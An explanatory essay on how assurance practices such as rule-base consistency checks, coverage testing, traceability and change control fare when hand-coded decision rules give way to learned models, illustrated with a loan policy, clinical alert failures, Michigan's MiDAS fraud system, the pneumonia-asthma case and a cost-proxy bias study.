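# What assurance practices are lost when hand-coded rules give way to learned models

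## Rule-based and learned decision software

Lenders, card companies, hospitals and online platforms use software to help make large numbers of similar decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, block a payment or take down a post, and which patient a doctor should see first. There are two basic ways to build that software. A *rule base* is a set of if-then rules that people write and a program runs. A *learned model* is a decision function whose parameters a training procedure fits to past cases, so no one writes its logic by hand.

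*Assurance* is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. Many of its usual methods were developed for logic that a person could read. An auditor could compare the rules with the written policy, trace a decision to the line of code that produced it, and ask who had approved the last change. Learned models now make many of these decisions, and it is not obvious which of the old methods still work on them.

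### One loan decision, made two ways

A lender's policy might be to decline a loan if debt payments exceed 43% of income, or if the applicant missed a payment in the last year and has a credit score below 620.

The lender is imaginary, but both numbers have been used as limits in US mortgage lending. Regulators once capped debt payments at 43% of income for a class of mortgage that gives the lender some protection from liability. In December 2020 they published a rule replacing the cap with thresholds based on the price of the loan (Federal Register, 2020). Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from US lenders, required a minimum credit score of 620 in its automated underwriting system until November 2025, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025).

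The policy is to decline an application if debt payments exceed 43% of income, or if the applicant both missed a payment in the last year and has a score below 620. Each of these three conditions is either true or false, which gives eight combinations. Five lead to a decline and three to an approval, and a person can check all eight by hand in a couple of minutes.

Now suppose the lender trains a model on its old loans instead. The model takes the same three inputs and outputs an estimated probability of default, and the lender declines anyone whose probability lies above a *threshold*, say 10%. Logistic regression is one of the simplest models for the job. It computes a weighted sum

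z = 1.2 + 0.05 × (debt payments as % of income) + 0.9 × (1 if a missed payment, otherwise 0) − 0.01 × (credit score)

and turns it into a probability with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The four numbers in the sum are made up for illustration; in a real model they would come out of training. The 10% would not. Someone at the lender has to pick it.

| Debt payments, % of income | Missed payment | Credit score | Under the rules | Default probability | Under the model |
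|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | yes | 640 | approve | 9.5% | approve |
| 44 | no | 760 | decline | 1.5% | approve |
| 42 | yes | 625 | approve | 11.4% | decline |
| 20 | yes | 610 | decline | 4.7% | approve |

The applicant with the 760 score breaks the income rule by one percentage point, and under the rules nothing else in the file can make up for that. In the model, the high score more than makes up for it. The applicant at 42% and 625 narrowly passes every rule, but the model declines the application because of the combined effect of three middling inputs. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) drew the same contrast between the "hurdles" that loan officers often set, where failing any one can lead to denial, and scoring systems, where strength in one area can offset weakness in another. Which approach is better depends on which applicants would have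 repaid, and the table does not show that.

### The forms in between

Rules and neural networks are the ends of a range. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) sort systems by how much data determine the way inputs become outputs. They wanted to know which credit scoring systems count as AI under the European AI Act, but their scale is useful for other purposes too. At level 0, people fix everything, as in the lender's policy. At level 1, people choose the formula and data determine its parameters, as in the logistic regression above. At level 2, data also determine which options are selected from a list people made in advance, such as which inputs to keep. At level 3, data determine the structure itself, and at level 4, they also determine the features it uses.

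Among learned models, the points-based scorecard is the closest to a rule base. A developer divides each input into ranges, or bins, and computes a "weight of evidence" for each bin, which is the logarithm of the share of all repaying borrowers who fall in it minus the logarithm of the share of all defaulters who do. A logistic regression on those values then yields whole-number points that can be added by hand. Poretschkin and Naeven built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. On one of them, a borrower with no payment 30 to 59 days late in the past two years gets 8 points, one with a single such payment loses 13, and one with two or more loses 28. Every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment, so the 21-point drop for a first late payment roughly halves them.

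An algorithm chose the bins for one of the two scorecards, and the researchers chose them by hand for the other, using tables of default rates. The scorecards look much alike and rank borrowers almost equally well, with AUROC scores of 0.852 and 0.850, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Yet Poretschkin and Naeven place the automated one at level 3 and the manual one at level 1. This is awkward for assurance because a reviewer who sees only the finished scorecard cannot tell how much of its logic a person considered.

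Boosted trees can represent interactions between inputs. A decision tree is a branching series of if-then questions that an algorithm picks from the data, in effect a small rule base that nobody wrote. Boosting trains hundreds of small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors that the earlier trees leave, and adds up their outputs. The lender's policy contains an interaction, because a missed payment matters only when the score is below 620. Trees can express this easily, but the logistic regression above cannot, since it adds the same 0.9 for everyone who missed a payment. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives a realistic case, in which the effect of heavy use of available credit varies with the borrower's payment history and the age of the credit file.

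Accuracy also improves measurably. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods, in which models that combine many smaller ones gained 3 to 5 points (0.03 to 0.05 on the scale above). However, a lender whose model combines hundreds of decision trees has no table of coefficients to give a regulator.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, and training shapes the intermediate quantities as well as the final one. None of the intermediate quantities need correspond to "debt burden" or any other idea that a loan officer would recognise. Language models are very large neural networks trained on text, and an operator can use one by placing a written policy in the prompt next to the case. The lender could paste in its one-sentence policy unchanged. This restores a text that people can read,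 but a language model does not execute it the way a program executes a rule. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) warn in *Policy-as-Prompt* that even switching from paragraphs to bullet points can change the output.

Most working systems combine rules and learned models. Even the lender's rule base uses a credit score, which is the output of a statistical model. Fannie Mae instead applied a rule before a model, requiring borrowers to have a minimum credit score before its own risk model assessed them. In *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*, the company explains that it now relies on a minimum threshold on its own risk assessment instead, and that it expects the change to have a negligible effect on the number of approvals.

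The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises what 13 European banks told the ECB, their supervisor. Learned models for credit mostly ran alongside older tools. Fraud models raised alerts for investigators to follow up, and lenders fully automated only some small retail loans. None of the banks let a model keep learning after deployment, so their deployed models, like a rule base, stay fixed until someone replaces them.

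### How four fields moved

Lending was the first field to adopt learned models, which replaced human judgement more than software rules. The economist David Durand applied a statistical method to instalment loans in 1941. Department stores and finance companies took up scoring in the late 1950s, most of the largest US banks and card issuers had it by the end of the 1970s, and mortgage lenders followed in the 1990s. According to the Federal Reserve, the main attractions are scale and consistency, since a lender pays little more to score a few million applications than a few hundred, and identical files get identical treatment. Logistic regression had become the standard by the 1990s. Fast boosted-tree software arrived in 2016 and 2017, but according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* it has not displaced logistic regression in regulated retail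 lending. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report that the banks in the European workshops did rely mainly on tree-based models. They caution against generalising from those banks, which supervisors had picked from among known users of AI.

Card fraud detection moved quickly to learned models. Falcon, a neural network that scores card transactions in real time, went on sale in 1992, according to FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*. Five years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Weapons Technology Aids in War Against Credit Card Fraud* reported that theft and counterfeiting cost US banks about $1.5 billion a year and described how the system built a spending profile for each cardholder. Nobody could write such profiles by hand for millions of people, and a fixed list of suspicious patterns becomes less useful once thieves work out what is on it. Banks in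 the ECB workshops named higher accuracy and fewer false alarms as the benefits.

Medicine had rule-based software by the early 1980s. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, mention one such program, ONCOCIN, which helped doctors choose chemotherapy treatments. Triage rules, which sort patients by urgency, stayed on paper for longer. In the 1990s emergency departments adopted protocols such as the Manchester Triage System, in which a nurse follows a flowchart for the patient's main complaint. From the late 2010s some hospitals added models trained on patient records, partly because the protocols put so many patients into the same middle category. The models usually advise a nurse or doctor rather than replace the protocol.

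Content moderation began with lists of forbidden words and digital fingerprints of known images. Users evaded both with small alterations, and the volume of posts kept growing, so during the 2010s platforms turned to classifiers trained on examples that human reviewers had labelled. Palla and colleagues describe the current move to language models that receive the policy as text. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of Meta's human review requests.

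### What there is to check

A *specification* is a statement of what a system must and must not do, against which someone can check it. It is distinct from the need behind it, and a mismatch between the two can be dangerous. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) retells the case of a computer-controlled chemical reactor whose programmers were told to leave all controlled variables unchanged if a fault occurred. The engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean software values such as valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, and the reactor overheated. The lender's policy is similarly unclear about whether a payment three days late counts as missed and whether income is measured before or after tax.

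*Verification* is checking that a system meets its specification, and *validation* is checking that it serves its purpose in actual use. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe these with the old slogans "building the system right" and "building the right system". (Banks use "validation" more broadly, for the whole independent review of a model.) To verify the lender's program, a tester runs the eight combinations and compares the results with the policy. To validate it, someone must find out whether the policy separates people who repay from people who do not. This is harder, partly because the lender never sees whether declined applicants would have repaid.

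Preece notes in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a 1994 survey, that verification tests come out true or false, while a result such as the percentage of test cases handled as expected needs interpretation, such as deciding whether 94% is good enough. Shaw argues that assurances about generative AI's results can only be probabilistic.

*Traceability* is the ability to link each requirement to the part of the system that implements it, and each decision to the parts that produced it. *Change control* is the procedure for proposing, assessing, testing, approving, recording and, if necessary, reversing a change.

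Six properties of the lender's small rule base make all of this easy. Large rule bases often had these properties only in part, and most of them are in doubt for a learned model.

1. A readable requirement. The policy is one sentence, and a manager, a regulator or an applicant can read it and object to it.
2. Checkable completeness and consistency. Eight combinations cover every possible case, and none of them leads to two different answers.
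3. A trace for each decision. If the lender declines someone at 44%, the income rule is the reason, and the file can show it.
4. Repeatable output. The same application gets the same answer next year if no one has changed the rules. A logistic regression or a set of boosted trees keeps this property as long as it stays frozen; with a language model the operator cannot take it for granted.
5. Changes with local effect. If the lender raises 43% to 45%, the outcome can change only for applicants between those two figures. Retraining the model can move all four of its numbers at once, and with them the probability of every applicant.
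6. A named person who approved the logic. Somebody signed off 43%. With the model, somebody can sign off the training data, the test results and the 10% threshold, but no one at the lender ever decided that a missed payment should count for 0.9.

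## How a rule base is checked, and what the checks miss

A person can check the lender's policy on one sheet of paper. Working rule bases, often written by several people, have hundreds or thousands of rules, too many for anyone to keep in mind at once. In the early 1980s researchers began writing programs to check rule bases, and one of the first came from a cancer clinic.

### A checker for chemotherapy rules

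ONCOCIN helped doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic choose chemotherapy for patients on experimental treatment plans. Oncologists supplied its rules through programmers, which left plenty of room for gaps and misunderstandings. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* describes a checker that Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe built alongside ONCOCIN and first published in 1982. The checker examines the rules without running them, so it can find errors before anyone has collected test cases.

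It starts by sorting the rules into groups. All the rules that set the same quantity in the same setting go together, for example all those that set the dose of the drug Cytoxan within a drug combination known as CVP. For each group the checker collects every condition that any of the rules uses. It then lists all the combinations of values those conditions can take, writes beside each one what the rules conclude, and looks for four patterns:

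- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the looser rule applies whenever the stricter one does.
- Missing rule: no rule applies to a combination.

The Cytoxan rules use three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts are good enough to avoid a dose reduction, which cycle of chemotherapy this is, and which cycle it is since significant radiation. A cycle number could be any whole number, but the rules mention only 1, so the checker needs just two values for each, "1" and "other". That makes eight combinations, as in the lender's policy.

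Someone had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether this had broken anything. The four combinations with good blood counts were fine. One of them has its own rule, rule 80, which sets a dose of 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface. Rule 76 also applies there and gives a different dose, but the checker did not report a conflict because ONCOCIN uses rule 76 only as a default when every ordinary rule has failed. All four combinations with low blood counts had problems. In one, two rules set the same dose; in another, two rules set different doses; and the remaining two had no rule.

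The checker can write out a missing rule in English. One such rule applied to low blood counts in the first cycle with no recent course of radiation, and ended "Conclude that the current attenuated dose is..." with a blank for the expert to fill in. The checker could detect that a dose was missing but could not determine what it should be. It also could not have detected the error if the 250 in rule 80 had been a typo for 150.

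Suwa and colleagues note that, of the first three patterns, only a conflict is certain to be an error. Redundant rules do no harm in ONCOCIN until someone revises one and forgets the other, but in systems that add up evidence from several rules, they cause the same evidence to be counted twice. Some of the "missing" rules concern patients who do not exist, such as a pregnant man or an alcoholic infant, and a person who knows medicine has to dismiss them. One of these false alarms was still useful, because discussing it led the team to realise that several of their yes-or-no conditions were really different values of a single variable.

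Regular checks while ONCOCIN was being built found rules that the oncologist had overlooked. They also found conflicts and redundancies, which generally arose because someone had filed a rule under the wrong drug or treatment. Other groups built on the idea. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987), in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, applied a checker called CHECK to a wide variety of rule bases. CHECK also charted which rules depend on which.

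### Four tests for the loan rule

A clean set of rules can still turn into a faulty program, so someone also has to test the program. *Coverage* measures how much of a system's logic a set of tests has exercised. The lender can get full coverage by testing all eight combinations of its conditions. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, a standard that aviation regulators expect for the most safety-critical flight software, needs fewer tests. It requires, for each condition, a pair of tests in which only that condition changes and the decision changes with it. Four tests are enough for the lender's policy.

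| Test | Debt payments, % of income | Missed payment | Credit score | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | yes | 600 | decline |
| 2 | 40 | no | 600 | approve |
| 3 | 40 | yes | 640 | approve |
| 4 | 45 | yes | 640 | decline |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the missed payment and give opposite results. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the credit score in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the debt payments.

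Such tests are good at finding structural errors. Suppose the programmer had misplaced the brackets, so that the program declined people with high debts or a missed payment, but only if their score was also below 620. Test 4 would then produce an approval and reveal the mistake.

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Testing every combination of n yes-or-no conditions takes 2^n tests, while modified condition/decision coverage takes as few as n + 1 when no condition appears twice. With 10 conditions, that is 1,024 tests against 11, and with 20, more than a million against 21. Neural networks contain no written conditions to count, so researchers have had to devise other measures for them.

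Tests with full coverage can still miss a wrong number. If the programmer typed 44 instead of 43, all four tests would pass, and so would all eight combinations if the tester kept using 40% and 45%. An applicant at 43.5% would get a loan that the policy forbids. To find this error, a tester has to try values right beside the limit, such as 43.0 and 43.1.

### How many faults the tools found

Few people measured how well these checks worked. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet did so in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* by planting faults in a realistic system. They started with a 207-rule program that a French company had developed for the European Space Agency to manage satellite batteries. They made three copies with 77 faults in all, then ran three tools on each copy: a consistency checker, a simple completeness checker, and a tool that generates test cases.

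| Type of fault | Planted | Found by any tool | Consistency checker | Completeness checker | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 13 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong value of an attribute | 14 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong, extra or missing condition | 13 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Missing conclusion | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deleted rule | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
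| Editing slip | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 30 | 26 | 25 |

Together the tools found 71% of the faults, but none found more than 39% alone. They did worst on wrong numbers, which the lender's four tests would also miss. Neither checker could detect wrong numbers, and the test generator picked its values at random instead of near the limits in the rules.

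Testing also took the most time. Analysing the results took two days per copy, compared with four hours for the completeness check and two hours for the consistency check. Even the largest set of test cases triggered only 46% of the rules. Test sets with higher coverage usually found more faults, but in one copy the set designed to trigger 46% of the rules found fewer than the set designed to trigger 37.5%.

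In an earlier experiment at the University of Minnesota, by contrast, manual testing did very well and a basic consistency checker did poorly. Preece and colleagues attributed this partly to the system's small size, since it had only 41 rules and a tester could run every case.

The 71% covers only faults defined as departures from the original program. No battery experts took part, and the researchers used that program as their answer key, which let them spot numerical differences that an expert might have missed. However, if the original was wrong about how batteries fail, the experiment could not have credited any tool for detecting the error. Evidence on whether the original was right came from separate work, which compared the battery manufacturer's numerical model with experimental results.

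### Rules in use

All these methods work best on rules that go unchanged for a while. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer systems, had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and the company developed a new rule language for its successor. The lender can raise 43% to 45% and know exactly whom this affects, but in a large rule base, where the conclusion of one rule can be a condition of another, an edit may affect rules far from the one edited.

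Rules can also fail when nobody has touched them. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. It suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) reconstructed the failure in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, and new patients had to take it for a year before the alert could apply, so the error had no visible effect for the first year. The number of alerts then fell slowly. In February 2013 one of the researchers found the problem by chance, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration of the system. They estimated that 9,774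 alerts had failed to appear, though several of these could concern the same patient.

The amiodarone rule's logic had not changed, so a checker like ONCOCIN's would have found nothing wrong with it, even though code 40 no longer covered every patient taking the drug.

Two of the hospital's other failures also began outside the rules. In one, a separate service that sorts drugs into classes began returning an empty list for the class containing aspirin after a server restart. For 19 days, the system suggested that doctors prescribe aspirin or a similar drug to heart patients who were already taking one. In the other, a software upgrade that included some code cleanup caused reminders to order a mammogram and a Pap smear to appear in the record of a two-month-old boy. The upgrade set off about 1.24 million alerts, when the researchers would have expected 381,000.

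The fourth failure was an editing mistake. Somebody who may have opened the wrong rule added conditions on sex and smoking status to a rule about lead tests for two-year-olds. They did not specify which values should match, so both conditions were always false. The alert failed for 850 days, and the researchers estimate that about 177,000 alerts did not fire. Existing methods could have caught the mistake. The consistency checker in the satellite study looks for conditions that can never be true, and a *regression test*, which reruns old cases after a change to find correct behaviour that the change has broken, would also have found it. The hospital did not run regression tests on rules that nobody meant to change.

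Wright and colleagues also asked chief medical information officers at other organisations about such malfunctions. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one, and 11 saw four or more a year. The researchers recruited through a professional mailing list and do not treat the answers as representative, so the survey shows that malfunctions were not confined to Boston but not how common they are across hospitals. Of the 29 officers, 24 had learned of malfunctions from user reports and only 9 from ongoing system testing. Users are quick to complain about too many alerts but much less likely to notice when one is missing.

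Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later found similar failures across organisations and record systems, with changed codes and software upgrades again among the causes. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, added nine cases involving the way a patient takes a drug.

### Michigan's fraud findings

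The best-known failure of a rule base is probably MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. From October 2013, the state's unemployment agency used it to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the steps MiDAS followed in a December 2020 opinion, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, and called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

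MiDAS ran on "logic trees", which are branching if-then rules. When a claimant's record did not match the wages that an employer reported, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 on paper, the system made a finding of intentional fraud by default. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also indicated that the error was unintentional. The program could not assess intent. The system then billed the claimant for the overpayment and a penalty of up to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, who says she never saw her questionnaire, was billed $34,475, of which $7,095 was the overpayment.

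Most accounts give the error rate of Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings as 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* reported that figure in December 2016 alongside a total of 53,633 flagged cases, but the state had reviewed only some of them. The 93% applied to about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, according to the Associated Press (2017). Another figure, 92%, comes from a state audit and covers only appeals, where fraud findings were upheld in just 8% of cases, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so this figure is weak evidence about everyone else.

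The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives fuller numbers. The agency reviewed 62,784 cases in which someone received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and the agency reversed 85% of them. In the other 22,589, the computer had started the case and an investigator had then handled it, and the agency reversed 44% of these. In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 cases, or 70%, the figure in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

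The counts changed during the review. Three months before the August figures, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported a total of roughly 50,000 cases, with some staff involvement in 28,000. The August figures, 85% for software alone and 70% overall, are better to use because they cover the whole review.

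In most of the reversed cases, the agency says, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. This points to the rules as the main cause, since they treated a failure to reply as intent to commit fraud. The contractor that wrote the code implemented the trees that the agency supplied, and an agency witness testified that the agency alone controlled them. Comparing the program with its specification would not have exposed the problem, because the specification contained it. A completeness check would also have missed it, because the trees did have an answer for people who did not reply, even though that answer was wrong.

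People could read these rules, and at least one of them objected. According to a later opinion by the same District Court, Stephen Geskey, an attorney at the agency, testified that he had recommended against the fraud trees and that his advice "went unheeded".

According to the agency, imported data played a smaller part. It mentions "other cases" in which employers had reported wages by the quarter and the claimant had not earned them in the weeks in question. Northern Express describes a woman whose employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures did not match, and MiDAS classified this as fraud.

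It is harder to say how much the lack of human review contributed. The gap between the 85% and 44% error rates suggests that investigators helped, but the cases that reached them may have been different. Even with investigators involved, nearly half of the findings were wrong. One likely reason is that staff could decide cases with the same logic trees, in which case they were only carrying out the rule by hand. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and that November the US Department of Labor formally found that the automatic findings had violated federal regulations.

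MiDAS also had ordinary programming faults. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that a later state audit found the agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time and had not programmed its fraud software correctly. Comparing the program with the law on penalties could have caught that. The wrongful findings cost the state $20.8 million in refunds, and a court approved a further $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

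### What the rules guaranteed

Reviewers can check a group of rules for internal consistency, at least when the group is small enough to tabulate. A table with no conflicts proves that those rules are consistent in every case, which no number of test runs on a large system can do.

Errors could also be traced to specific rules, as long as someone kept the records. In Michigan, the court could point to the branch that turned an unanswered form into a fraud finding. In Boston, the change log for the lead-test rule had no entry since 2006 and the automatic audit log was faulty, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes. Once they could compare the old versions of the rule, they found that two stray conditions explained the whole failure.

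Rule bases were never guaranteed to fit the world. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the Mayo Clinic, where an alert warns staff when an infectious patient is not under the right isolation precautions. In April 2023, staff suddenly began to override it far more often. The technical team found no logical error and no change to the system, but the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time.

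The lender is in the same position, since nothing in its eight cases ever proved that 43% is the right place to stop lending.

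## Specifying a model that learns from examples

The lender's rule base hardly needs a separate specification. The policy is one sentence, the program is the same sentence in code, and a tester can compare the two clause by clause. Nobody writes such a sentence for a learned model, except where an operator writes a policy into a language model's prompt. The lender instead chooses a set of past loans, a *label* (the recorded outcome that the model should predict), and an *objective* (a formula that scores how well predictions match labels). A training procedure then searches for the parameters with the best score. The lender has to get anything else it wants by limiting the model or checking it afterwards.

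### What the loan model's objective leaves out

The usual objective for logistic regression is the average log loss. For each of N old loans, let y be 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid, and let p be the model's probability of default. Training picks the four numbers in the weighted sum to minimise

L = −(1/N) × Σ [ y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) ]

where Σ adds up the bracket over all the loans. Only one half of the bracket counts for any given loan. Take a borrower with a predicted default probability of 9.5%, like the first applicant in the earlier table. If this borrower repays, the loan contributes −ln(0.905), or 0.10. If the borrower defaults, it contributes −ln(0.095), or 2.35. A model gets a low total by giving high probabilities to the borrowers who defaulted and low ones to those who repaid.

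This formula contains none of the old policy. It has no 43% limit, so if the lender adopted that limit for legal protection, that protection is lost. It does not link missed payments to scores below 620. It also does not ensure that a missed payment counts against an applicant, because the data determine the sign of that weight unless the lender adds a monotonic constraint. The formula omits the 10% threshold, so it does not specify how many good customers the lender would turn away to avoid one bad loan. Someone still has to decide what counts as a default.

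The old policy does affect the data. If the lender always followed its rules, it made loans in only three of the eight combinations of conditions, so there are no outcomes for the other five. The model still gives the applicant at 44% and 760 a default probability of 1.5%, by extending a pattern from borrowers at or below 43%. That estimate could be right, but the training data has no loans to check it against.

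### Pneumonia and asthma

Hospital records can have the same kind of gap. In the 1990s, US researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, which would save money and usually be more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting death from a patient's findings on admission. The researchers had records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They built the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

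The researchers used each model to select the patients it rated most likely to survive, then counted how many of those had died. With every model, when they selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. Across the range they examined, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

All these patients had been in hospital, so to use the models for deciding who could go home, the researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption openly. A trial that assigned patients to home or hospital at random would provide the ideal data, but they considered it unethical.

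A model can learn a real pattern from its examples that is unsafe to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method, which produced readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A triage tool that relied on this pattern would tend to send them home without that care.

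The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC (called AUROC in the earlier discussion of scorecards) is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so the network ranked 86% of such pairs correctly. A high AUC does not rule out the asthma problem. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so the asthma pattern helps a model to rank them.

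The researchers assumed that the network had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without asthmatics or removing asthma from the inputs. They rejected the network because nobody could tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this pattern was a single weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

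This account was published almost two decades after the events, though Caruana had worked on the original study. The 1997 paper mentions neither the asthma rule nor the two AUC figures, but it warns that a trained network is difficult to inspect or modify. The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 may also overstate the performance given up, since the network led by only about 0.02 on the dataset of 14,199 patients. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a study would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million cases to establish a difference between logistic regression and another method on their own measure.

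### Editing one term

Caruana and colleagues went back to those 14,199 patients with a type of model that people can read and edit, called a generalized additive model. With p as the probability of death and x₁, x₂ and so on as the patient's findings, it has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

β₀ is a baseline. Each single-input f is a curve that training fits to one finding, such as age, and a doctor can look at it on a graph. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The terms with two inputs capture interactions, such as the one between age and cancer, and a doctor can view them as heat maps. The pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs.

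The researchers also tried the method on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They trained those models on 195,901 patients, with 3,956 inputs per patient. The table gives the AUC on both tasks.

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single terms only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
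| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs scored highest on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s network's lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at roughly the same level. On this evidence, the hospital project would have lost little or no accuracy by using this readable model if it had existed then.

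The new model also learned the asthma pattern, but as a visible negative term. Suppose the term is −0.4 (an invented value) and the baseline and all other terms for a patient add up to −2.2. The total is then −2.6, a predicted risk of death of 6.9%. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the predicted risk rises to 10%. Predictions for patients without asthma don't change, so the edit is as local as raising the lender's limit from 43% to 45%.

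Choosing the new value is harder. The data contain no asthmatics who stayed at home, so a doctor has to supply the number from medical knowledge. The test set cannot confirm that number either. The edited model may well get a slightly lower AUC, because the asthma pattern holds among the test patients.

Other terms may also need editing. The model predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive care was again the reason. Researchers on the earlier project had not noticed either pattern. A doctor can look through 56 graphs, but the readmission model had more than 4,000 terms. If someone removes asthma and retrains the model, it may learn part of the same pattern from related inputs such as wheezing.

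Even a carefully edited model predicts death under hospital care. To address this, Cooper and colleagues planned to build new models on data from another pneumonia study, which had followed patients treated at home as well as in hospital.

### Cost as a label for illness

The pneumonia label at least recorded the right kind of event. Often the outcome that matters is missing from the records, so developers use a *proxy label*, a recorded outcome that stands in for it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example, a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, models of this type covered about 200 million people a year.

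The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The study compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later health and costs.

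The model's cost predictions were similarly accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers suggest that poorer access to care and lower trust in the health system are among the likely causes. Because less was spent on Black patients' care, an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were.

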